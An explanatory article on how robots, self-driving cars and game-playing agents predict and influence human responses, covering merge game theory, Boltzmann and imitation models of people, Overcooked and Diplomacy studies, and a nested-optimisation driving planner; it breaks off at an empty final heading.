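# How AI agents account for their influence on human choices: from driving to collaborative tasks

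## When an agent's choices change what people do

When a car merges from an on-ramp into a full lane, it depends on the driver behind the gap to let it in, and what that driver does depends partly on the car. The driver will often slow down if the car edges over the line, but has no reason to if it hangs back. People use this influence all the time in heavy traffic without much thought. Engineers who write software for self-driving cars have to decide whether and how the car's plans should account for it.

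Any agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that works near people can influence what they do. For example, the way a robot arm holds out a mug affects how a person grips it. Influence, in the broad sense, is a change in a person's actions or strategy that the agent's behaviour causes, whether or not anyone designed for it. Research on the subject draws on robotics, game theory and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The hard cases are those in which the agent's interests and the person's partly agree and partly conflict. When a self-driving car and a human driver meet at an on-ramp, both benefit from avoiding a crash, but each would also benefit from going first.

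### Obstacles, reactions and responses

The simplest design treats people as moving obstacles. The software predicts where each nearby car will go and steers around the predicted paths. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) calls this the common assumption in the driving industry. It works badly in dense traffic. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) notes that such cars may never get to merge onto a highway, or they get stuck at four-way stops. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the scene is so crowded that the planner rates every path as unsafe and the robot stops. Performance drops well before the robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre,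 and another in which the robot did not freeze until 0.55.

A more accurate forecast does not solve this problem. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) point out in *INTERACT* that a forecast that ignores the car's own plan amounts to assuming that nobody will react to the car. Such a forecast never includes anyone making room for it.

A reactive design keeps revising its plan as people move. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a robot, trying to visit every target as quickly as possible. One version of the robot worked out a joint plan at the start and stuck to its own half. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, and teams with that robot finished significantly faster. Reacting tends to come too late for a merge, though, because a reactive car waits for a gap to open, and in dense traffic the gap may open only after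 the car has started to move.

The remaining option is to plan with the response in mind. For each manoeuvre the car might make, the software predicts how the other driver would respond, then picks the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) write this as an optimisation. The robot chooses its actions *a* to maximise R(*a*, g(*s*, *a*)), where *s* is the current situation, R is the robot's total reward and g is the human model, which predicts what the person will do. The three designs differ in the inputs to g. An obstacle planner computes g without *a*. A reactive planner updates g whenever *s* changes, but still without *a*. The robot's own move can change the prediction only when *a* is an input to g.

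Two simulation studies from 2026 give an idea of how much this matters by changing the forecasting while keeping the underlying planner the same. In 30 simulated lane changes, Distelzweig and colleagues replaced a forecast that depended on the car's plan with one that did not. The driving score fell by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, the forecast that ignored the plan scored 0.14 points higher. Forecasts that depend on the car's plan seem to help when the car's move changes what others do, and very little otherwise.

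*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. When a car had to squeeze into an adjacent lane, the paper's response-aware planner merged in 75% of runs, against 37.5% for a planner that forecast first and planned second. (The paper reports 20 runs per method, though these percentages fit 16.) On an on-ramp, the response-aware planner never crashed, and the forecast-first planner crashed in 10% of runs. But three other planners, which also let the forecast depend on the car's plan but handled the uncertainty more crudely, crashed in 15% to 25% of runs because they wrongly predicted that the other car would yield. These are differences of a few crashes in 20 runs, and in both studies the other drivers were programs. Still, a planner that predicts people's responses wrongly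 may well be worse than one that ignores them.

### The merge as a game

Game theory has terms for these situations. A player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome. A reward, or payoff, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. A best response is the action or policy that serves a player best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, while in a general-sum game the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict.

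*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes merging as a "merge or yield" negotiation. The small table below shows its structure with illustrative payoffs, listing the robot's first in each pair.

| | Human yields | Human holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Robot waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the robot merges and the human holds speed, they collide. If the robot waits and the human yields, both slow down unnecessarily. This is a general-sum game because the sum of the two payoffs varies by cell (4, −20, 0 or 4).

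The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the robot merges and the human yields. The robot's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it alone switched to waiting, and the human's would fall from 1 to −10 if they alone switched to holding speed. In the other, the robot waits and the human holds speed, and again either side would lose by switching alone. The robot prefers the first equilibrium and the human the second, and the table doesn't determine which will occur.

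Who commits first can determine the outcome. Suppose the robot commits first and the human sees it. The human's best response to a merge is to yield, which gives the robot a payoff of 3, and the best response to waiting is to hold speed, which gives the robot 1. So the robot merges. If the human had committed first, by closing the gap, the robot's best response would have been to wait, for a payoff of 1. In leader-follower planning, also called Stackelberg planning, the agent plans as if it moves first and the person then responds.

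The "as if" matters because no rule of the road gives the robot the lead. Mustafa and colleagues warn that assuming it leads can bias a planner towards aggression. Dragan argues for using the assumption anyway because the obvious alternative, modelling the person as solving the whole game, has three problems: the computation is intractable; where the two sides' rewards differ, there will be many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind; and people do not make everyday decisions that way. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner meant both to react to other drivers and to influence them, using repeated rounds of best responses. In the merge table, the result of the plain version of that procedure depends on its first guess. The robot waits if the procedure starts with the human holding speed, but the human yields if it starts with the robot merging.

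### Why a model of the opponent is optional in a zero-sum game

Programs that play chess, Go or poker can beat people without any model of how people play. The merge example shows why if the robot's payoffs stay the same and the human's become their exact negatives, so that the human wants only to hurt the robot. If the robot merges with probability 1/14 and otherwise waits, its average payoff is 3 × 1/14 = 3/14 when the human yields and −10 × 1/14 + 1 × 13/14 = 3/14 when the human holds speed. The robot therefore averages about 0.21 without having to predict what the human will do.

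This is the robot's minimax policy, the one with the best worst case. If the robot merged more often, a human could push its average payoff below 3/14 by holding speed, and if it merged less often, a human could do so by yielding. The human can limit the robot to 3/14 by yielding 11 times in 14. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value like this, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep them from exceeding. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced game, a minimax player will not lose on average against any opponent.

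A model of the person can still improve the robot's result, though the robot doesn't need the extra gain. Against a human who always yields, the minimax robot still gets 0.21, when it could get 3 by merging every time.

A recent example comes from Generals.io, a two-player online strategy game with a partly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that started from random play and trained only against itself, without human games and with no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder. Nobody has proved that this kind of self-play reaches the minimax policy in a game of this size, but these results are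 consistent with it coming close.

With the human's real payoffs restored, the robot that merges once in 14 times is still guaranteed 3/14, since the guarantee depends only on the robot's own payoffs. But the guarantee is now a poor goal, because the human is no longer trying to hurt the robot. Against a robot that nearly always waits, the human's best response is to hold speed. The robot then averages 0.21 and crashes once in 14 encounters, when always waiting would have given it 1.

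Playing one's part of an equilibrium does not help either, because the two players may follow different equilibria. In the merge table, if the robot plays its half of "merge, yield" while the human plays their half of "wait, hold speed", the robot merges, the human holds speed, and they collide. This mismatch cannot arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium policy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

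Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, make the same contrast with two small examples. In a zero-sum game, the agent picks the branch that would give it 3 against a perfect opponent, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In a game where both players receive the same payoff, the agent picks the branch that would give them both 8 if the human played perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and they both get 1, the worst result available. An agent should therefore plan for a partner's mistakes, which hurt it, whereas an opponent's mistakes help it.

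In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make and break alliances, and in the "no-press" version they may not send messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version of the game but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. They explain that there may be any number of conventions for how to cooperate, that people use only a few of them, and that nothing in self-play leads a program to those few. They trained their own program, Diplodocus, alongside a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

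Most of life is more like Diplomacy than chess in this respect. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that near-zero-sum games were rarer than one might expect in a sample of 1,000 games.

### People who choose well and people who do not

An agent that needs a human model also needs an assumption about how competent people are. According to Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it has been enough in competitive games and much of the research on driving to assume that people are near-optimal, meaning that they choose the best or nearly the best action for their own goals. Their paper focuses on settings where people choose badly because of bias or missing information, or where, as in conversation, they are not acting strategically.

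Hong and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot cooking together. The person starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because the tomatoes are close by. But the robot is clumsy at plating, so it would be more efficient for the robot to make the salad and the person to plate the main course. To get the person to switch, the robot might put a plate next to them, or even block their way to the tomatoes. It wouldn't need to do either if the person already understood the best division of labour. Placing the plate nearby works because people tend to do what is in front of them, a tendency that a model of an ideal cook leaves out. They then tested the idea with real players in a cooking video game.

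This division differs from the one between zero-sum and general-sum games, since driving is general-sum but falls on the near-optimal side. Assuming near-optimal behavior carries little risk in Go, because an opponent who falls short of it only makes the game easier. In a merge, the robot risks a collision if the assumption is wrong. Say the human yields to a merging robot with probability *q*. The robot's average reward for merging is then 3*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 13*q* − 10. Its reward for waiting is 1 if the human holds speed, so merging is better only if *q* is above 11/13, about 85%. Even with a driver who yields four times out of five, merging is worth 0.4 on average, less than waiting.

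The assumption that drivers act near-optimally has been useful to driving researchers, presumably because drivers have practice and a crash hurts them too. Mustafa and colleagues doubt it, noting that human drivers can be inconsistent and only partly rational. Near-optimality is best treated as a working assumption, and a weak one for a driver who has not seen the car.

### What counts as influence

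Sagheb and colleagues formally define influence more narrowly than the broad sense above. In their definition, a robot has an initial policy and a person has a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it both gives the robot a higher expected total reward than its initial policy and leads the person to follow a policy different from their baseline when interacting with it. A robot that brakes for no reason and makes the driver behind it swerve has changed that driver's behaviour, but this does not count as influence because the robot has gained nothing.

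Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as intentional change that helps the robot, but their two conditions are looser than that description. Neither requires intention, and neither requires that the robot's gain come from the change in the person. The word "policy" is also ambiguous. A driver whose fixed rule is "yield to anyone who merges, otherwise hold speed" will act differently when the robot merges, but the rule stays the same, so on a strict reading the robot has not influenced that driver. Sagheb and colleagues probably don't intend the strict reading, since they count yielding as influence in their own driving studies.

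Neither condition concerns the person's own reward. In the merge table, when the robot switches from waiting to merging, its reward rises from 1 to 3 and the human's falls from 3 to 1, which counts as influence under the definition. In Sagheb and colleagues' first driving study, the robot earned more the slower the participant drove, while participants scored points for making progress. Apart from collisions, which were bad for both, the robot could gain only what the driver lost. The robot's effect on participants faded as they got used to the car. Dragan describes a robot that hands over an object at an angle that makes the easiest grip also comfortable for setting the object down. The person benefits from changing their grip, and the definition covers both this robot and the one that slows drivers down.

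## Choosing a model of how the person responds

A planner that accounts for its own influence needs a model of how the person responds, and designers have four main options. They can model the person as an exact optimiser, who always takes the action that earns them the most reward, or as a noisily rational chooser, who takes better actions more often than worse ones. They can use an imitation model, which predicts that the person will do what people did in recordings of similar situations. Or they can model the person as having a systematic bias, so that the person consistently misjudges something, such as the value of a distant reward.

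| Human model | What it needs | When it is a reasonable choice | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser | The person's reward and a way to compute their best action | Simple, familiar choices with a lot at stake | The agent waits for an ideal move that never comes |
| Noisily rational | The reward, and a number for how reliably the person follows it | Few recordings, and mistakes that vary at random | The same wrong prediction, however often the person does something else |
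| Imitation | Many recordings from the same setting | A stable task that people have already done many times | Strange predictions in situations that the recordings lack |
| Systematic bias | The reward and a theory of the mistake | A mistake that researchers understand well | Help with a problem that this person doesn't have |

A reward-based model can make predictions for a junction where nobody has recorded traffic, provided that the reward is right. Imitation needs recorded traffic, though it doesn't need a theory of what drivers want.

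### How much rationality to assume

The noisily rational model turns rewards into probabilities:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × R(*a*))

R(*a*) is the person's reward for action *a*, and β (beta) sets how reliably they pick the better action. The probability of each action is exp(β × R(*a*)) divided by the sum of these values over all available actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches the exact optimiser. This model is usually called Boltzmann rationality, and Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe it in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* as the most common way to allow for random departures from the best choice.

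In the merge game, a human who faces a merging robot gets 1 for yielding and −10 for holding speed. At β = 0.1, the weights on these choices are exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(−1) = 0.368, so the human yields with probability 1.105/1.473, or 0.75. The robot gets 3 if the human yields and −10 if not, which averages −0.25. If the robot waits instead, the human gets 3 for holding speed and 0 for yielding, and so holds speed with probability 0.57. The robot then averages 0.57. It should therefore wait at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.2 it should merge.

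| β | Chance that the human yields to a merge | Robot's average if it merges | Robot's average if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With the road and payoffs held fixed, changing the assumed rationality flips the decision at a β of about 0.135. β has to be estimated by observing people, because it depends on the units of reward and so has no natural default value. If every payoff is doubled, the same behaviour corresponds to half the β.

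The formula also makes a mistake less likely the worse its consequences are. At β = 0.5, the predicted chance that the human drives on into a merging robot is only 0.4%, because a crash is so much worse than yielding. That is plausible for a driver who is weighing the options, but a driver looking at a phone will miss the robot just as easily however bad the crash would be. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary with the situation, so a model could represent choices as careful in daylight and careless in fog.

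### Working back from choices to rewards

The merge table lists the human's payoffs, but a real driver's payoffs have to be estimated. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward from demonstrations, recordings of the person doing the task. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) applies it to driving in three steps.

The researcher first picks features that a driver might care about. Sadigh used distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to another car. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, whose weights are unknown. The noisy-choice formula, applied to whole stretches of driving, gives the probability of any path under any set of weights. An optimiser then searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The recordings came from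 a single driver among automated cars on fixed routes, yet a planner using the resulting model could still affect what other people did.

This version has no β because the weights absorb it. Suppose a driver yields to nine merges out of ten. The formula fits if β times the reward gap between yielding and holding speed equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A gap of 11 with β = 0.2 fits, and so does a gap of 2.2 with β = 1. A driver who cares a lot about crashes but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares less and chooses carefully. This doesn't matter for predicting what the driver will do at the next similar merge, but it matters if the agent is supposed to weigh the driver's interests against its own.

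Habitual mistakes cause a worse problem. The method treats mistakes as random, so it interprets anything a person does consistently as something they want. For example, it will infer that a driver who always brakes too late wants to brake late.

### Agents that have only played with themselves

An agent can also end up with a model of the person that nobody chose. Self-play, for example, prepares a program for a partner who acts as the program would. Carroll and colleagues tested such programs with human partners.

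The researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. The players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for each delivery. On each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The researchers used five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and another where neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

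For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people, split the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half. One model was the practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other stood in for the human in simulated tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even a plain imitation model. Agents from a population that had trained together showed the same pattern. The agent that had practised with the imitation model did much better with the stand-in.

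A planner that assumed an optimal partner had the same problem. It computed a near-optimal joint plan and updated it after every move by its partner, but its score fell drastically when the partner was the stand-in. Much of the loss seemed to come from the assumption that the partner would move efficiently, when people are much slower.

Carroll and colleagues then ran a study with 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitation model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored statistically significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

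In a kitchen with two pots, people used both, but the self-play agents used only the top one and would stand waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. This is influence in the broad sense, though nobody planned it and it didn't help the team.

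The gap between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and compensated for them, which the simulated partner could not do. A fixed imitation model cannot adjust either, so an agent that practises with one never learns to make use of a partner who adapts.

The imitation models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that broke the deadlock with a random action. A planner that assumed its partner would act exactly as one imitation model predicted got caught in loops when paired with the other model. The two kitchens where imitation worked worst were also the ones where people gained little from an agent trained with an imitation model.

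### Practising with many partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that the imitation model helped only because it was erratic and any sufficiently varied practice would have worked as well. They thought this unlikely, but *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) made it look much more likely.

Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. First, 32 agents learn the game separately through self-play, each from a different random starting point, so they can settle on different habits, such as which side to pass on. The researchers save three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one from the end of training. In the second stage, a new agent learns to score well with all 96 of these partners. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent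 adapts.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner.

The agent needed to practise with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones to perform well. With a stand-in for a human, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 if it had practised only with fully trained agents. With an untrained partner, it averaged 8.6, compared with 1.0. So an agent that has practised only with experts is badly prepared for a beginner, even if the experts had a variety of habits.

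The comparison put the rival method, which used human data, at somewhat of a disadvantage. Its model of human play came from half of a collection of just 25 games, and more recordings might have narrowed the gap. Strouse and colleagues also say that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large set of training partners, and that their method may produce poor partners if the game's reward differs from what people are trying to do.

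*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of the latter. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup, so self-play partners all learn to make onion soup. An agent that has practised with them then spoils the plans of a person who dislikes onions and is collecting tomatoes. The paper concludes that the agent should also practise with partners whose preferences look like mistakes when judged by the game's score.

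Other work tries to find more varied partners automatically. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to score badly with one another, which pushes each towards a different way of cooperating. In its Overcooked user study, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained with this method beat that figure, by a margin that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fits a model of possible partners to simulated agents, then adjusts the model using a limited amount of human play.

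Fictitious co-play serves a different purpose from the other human models. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that methods of this kind produce an agent that copes with many partners, but don't explicitly predict what a particular person will do. That may be enough for making soup together, but a car choosing between merging and waiting still needs to predict how people are likely to respond to each.

### Staying close to human play

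Imitation has another weakness in games that reward planning ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that imitation models of strong chess and Go players are weaker than the players they copy. Predictions based on imitation alone will therefore include blunders that a strong player would have foreseen.

Their remedy, which they call piKL in its Diplomacy version, assumes that each player wants a high reward but also tends to play as people usually do. Each player maximises

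expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is the imitation model's policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The weight λ (lambda) sets the strength of the pull towards ordinary human play. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the solution is

P(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(R(*a*)/λ)

This is the noisy-choice formula with 1/λ in place of β, and it starts from recorded human frequencies instead of equal odds. If drivers in the recordings yield to 80% of merges, the starting odds of yielding are 4 to 1. Applying the merge payoffs with λ = 10, equivalent to β = 0.1, multiplies those odds by exp(1.1), about 3, and raises the predicted chance of yielding to 92%. In Diplomacy, each player's reward depends on everyone else's moves, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for all players until their predicted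 policies settle.

The anchor improved both prediction and play. In chess, Jacob and colleagues added a search that stayed close to an imitation model of players rated about 1900, which raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Diplomacy without messages, the same method with one setting of λ predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. The self-play program DORA matched the human's order only 29.1% of the time.

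Diplodocus, a program that later placed first in a human tournament, used the same idea during training. Bakhtin and colleagues modeled the other players with a range of λ values, since some people stick to convention more than others, and used a small λ for the program's own moves. Those moves were therefore close to a best response to fairly conventional play.

In the tournament, each game had six humans and one program, so an equal share of the score would have been 14.3%. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, a program that had learned a best response to pure imitation averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%. Human data clearly helped, but each program played only 50 games, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the tournament alone can't show that anchoring beat a best response to imitation. A much larger set of games among programs gives better evidence that it did. In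 those games, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, against 18% for the best response to imitation.

Keeping the anchor in place throughout training also matters. When Bakhtin and colleagues started self-play from a policy that imitated people and then trained it without the anchor, the program drifted away from human play.

Cicero, a program for the full version of Diplomacy, added conversation by connecting a language model to a piKL planner (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A player's messages changed the imitation model's forecast of that player's moves, and the planner then accounted for whether the player would gain by moving differently. This gave Cicero some protection against broken promises without a separate lie detector at that stage. In 40 online games against 82 people, its average score was 25.8%, compared with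 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its model of people was still limited to the current turn, so it did not predict how a message might affect its relationship with a player later in the game.

### Mistakes that repeat

Noisy rationality assumes that each mistake is independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people are more consistent than this, because of biases, muscle memory or limited time to think. They describe a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the reward for each route is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as it did on the first, because it assumes that past actions don't help predict the next one once the current situation is known.

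At a merge, too, a model can be right about drivers on average and badly wrong about a particular driver. Suppose drivers yield 90% of the time overall. This could be because every driver refuses one merge in ten, or because one driver in ten always refuses. If the robot then sees the driver beside it shut out another car, merging is still worth 1.70 to the robot in the first case, but in the second it means a certain crash, worth −10.

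Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the noisy-choice formula to whole policies instead of separate courses of action:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the person can expect from following policy π. Before it meets anyone, the software builds a large family of plausible policies, most of them fairly good and each with its own habits. As it watches a person, it gives more weight to the policies that would have produced what it has seen. After four days of route A, most of the weight is on policies that take route A.

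In Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked together in three kitchens, the Boltzmann model and a self-play policy predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as imitation learning, using only the rules, the reward and the person's earlier moves in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes.

The evidence on collaboration is weaker. Agents trained with the new model outscored those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens, but their test partner was a simulated human. Giving an agent a memory of its partner's moves also made little difference, so it isn't clear that adapting to the individual caused the improvement. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may simply be harder to train. Their model also assumes that most people's policies are close to optimal, so it would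 probably do badly with someone who is completely lost. And it treats the person's policy as fixed, which rules out people who change strategy in response to the agent.

A more specific model includes the particular mistake a person makes. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) study tasks such as physical therapy, where the effort comes now and the benefit much later. Their simulated person plans perfectly but may discount the future too heavily. With a discount factor of 0.1, for example, a benefit of 10 that is two sessions away counts as only 0.1 today, so even a mildly unpleasant session doesn't seem worth it. With a factor of 0.9, the same benefit counts as 8.1.

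An agent that knows the cause of a mistake knows what to try. An app could ask the person to vividly imagine the future benefit, which may reduce the discounting, or it could make the exercise less burdensome. In one of Nofshin and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person who finds the exercise very unpleasant needs help with discounting just before reaching the goal. If an equally short-sighted person minds the exercise less, it helps to reduce the burden at the start. But the agent has to work out which kind of person it is helping from at most a few hundred interactions, and Nofshin and colleagues tested this only on simulated people.

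### Language models as human models

Large language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about how people behave, so it might be possible to ask one what a person will do instead. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested a version of this idea with GPT-4o, which is now well behind the state of the art. They started with a game in which each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, a player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

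Manning and Horton wrote prompts that told the language model to reason a certain number of steps ahead, then found the mixture of prompts that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They checked the mixture on variants of the game before using it elsewhere. This check mattered because prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched people in one variant but not in others.

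For the main test, they generated 883,320 new games, some cooperative and some zero-sum, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the prompted model gave 1.38 times as much probability to the actions people took as a Nash equilibrium did. The figure was 1.48 against a standard model in which players reason to different depths, and 1.54 against GPT-4o without the prompts. Unprompted GPT-4o therefore seems to have predicted these players less well than the equilibrium did, which is a warning to anyone who plans to use a language model without such prompts. The test also covered only first attempts at written games, which is very different from predicting how a driver will respond, within a second or so, to a car edging over the line.

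## Planning a car's moves around the other driver's response

The robot in the merge table has two options, but a real car has to choose a steering angle and an acceleration many times a second, while the driver beside it does the same. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, worked out how a car could search this much larger set of options and still account for the driver's response. Their method is a simple form of leader-follower planning, and much of the later work on interactive driving is either an extension or a critique of it.

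### How the planner works

Sadigh gives the full derivation in the 2017 dissertation. It starts with the motion of both cars together. The state *x* contains each car's position, heading and speed, and a function *f* gives the next state from the current one and both sides' controls:

*x*(t+1) = *f*(*x*(t), *u*_R(t), *u*_H(t))

Here *u*_R is the robot car's steering and acceleration, and *u*_H is the driver's. The software sets only *u*_R, but it also indirectly affects *u*_H because the driver reacts to the car. Engineers call a system underactuated when they can directly control only part of it, and Sadigh treats the two cars as one underactuated system.

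The planner then needs one reward for the driver and one for the car. The driver's reward, R_H, is a weighted sum of road features, with weights that Sadigh fitted to one person's driving using inverse reinforcement learning. The designer chooses the car's reward, R_R, which might include terms for reaching the left lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Both rewards are summed over a short period ahead.

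For any sequence of moves that the car might make, the planner predicts that the driver will reply with the sequence that earns them the most:

*u*_H\*(*x*, *u*_R) = argmax R_H(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H), choosing *u*_H

The car then chooses its own sequence with that reply built in:

*u*_R\* = argmax R_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H\*(*x*, *u*_R)), choosing *u*_R

"Argmax" means the choice that maximises the expression. The software must solve the driver's problem before it can score a plan, so one optimisation is nested inside the other. The fitting step assumed a noisily rational driver, but the planning step ignores the noise and predicts only the driver's best response.

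There are far too many plans to try them all. The software instead starts with one plan and repeatedly makes the small change that raises R_R fastest. The rate at which R_R rises as the plan changes, called the gradient, has two parts:

dR_R/d*u*_R = ∂R_R/∂*u*_R + (∂R_R/∂*u*_H) × (∂*u*_H\*/∂*u*_R)

The first part is the effect on the car's reward if the driver does nothing different. The second is the effect that comes through the driver, and its last factor is a problem because no formula exists for *u*_H\*. Sadigh gets around this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, a small change in *u*_H no longer improves R_H, so ∂R_H/∂*u*_H = 0. That has to stay true when the car changes its plan slightly and the driver adjusts. Differentiating the equation with respect to *u*_R gives

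∂*u*_H\*/∂*u*_R = −[∂²R_H/∂*u*_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂*u*_H∂*u*_R

The predicted reaction is large if the car's move greatly changes the driver's incentives, and small if departing from the best response would leave the driver much worse off.

The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes where both cars are and solves the whole problem again. This is called model predictive control. Sadigh describes the result as close to real time. However, the search finds only the best plan among those similar to the one it starts with, so it may miss a much better one. Dragan says such poor solutions become harder to escape as the model of the human gets more complex.

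### A small case with numbers

Suppose the driver chooses a speed *v*, and the car chooses *u*, how far it moves over towards the driver's lane. The driver maximises

−(*v* − 30)² − 4*uv*

so they like to travel at 30, but speed costs them more the further the car has moved over. The car maximises

(30 − *v*) − 0.25*u*²

so it gains when the driver slows down and pays a price for moving over.

For a planner that treats *v* as fixed, a nonzero *u* only adds a penalty, so it chooses *u* = 0. The driver stays at 30 and the car's reward is 0.

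A planner that includes the response first works out how the driver will react. The second derivative of the driver's reward with respect to *v* is −2, and the cross derivative is −4, so the formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ × (−4) = −2. The driver slows by 2 for each unit the car moves over, and the driver's best reply is *v*\* = 30 − 2*u*. Substituting this into the car's reward gives 2*u* − 0.25*u*², which is highest at *u* = 4. The driver then slows to 22, and the car's reward is 8 − 4 = 4.

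The driver's reward falls from 0 to −416, and they slow down only because staying at 30 would lower it further, to −480. The planner uses R_H to predict what the driver will do, but gives it no weight in R_R unless a designer adds a courtesy term.

Now suppose that the real driver minds the car's move only a quarter as much, and maximises −(*v* − 30)² − *uv*. Their best reply is *v* = 30 − 0.5*u*. The same move, *u* = 4, slows them only to 28, and the car earns 2 − 4 = −2, less than if it had ignored the response. Its best move was *u* = 1, which would have earned 0.25. In general, if each unit of *u* slows the driver by *s*, the planned move earns 4*s* − 4. It leaves the car better off only if the driver reacts more than half as strongly as the model predicts.

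### What the cars did, and how people reacted

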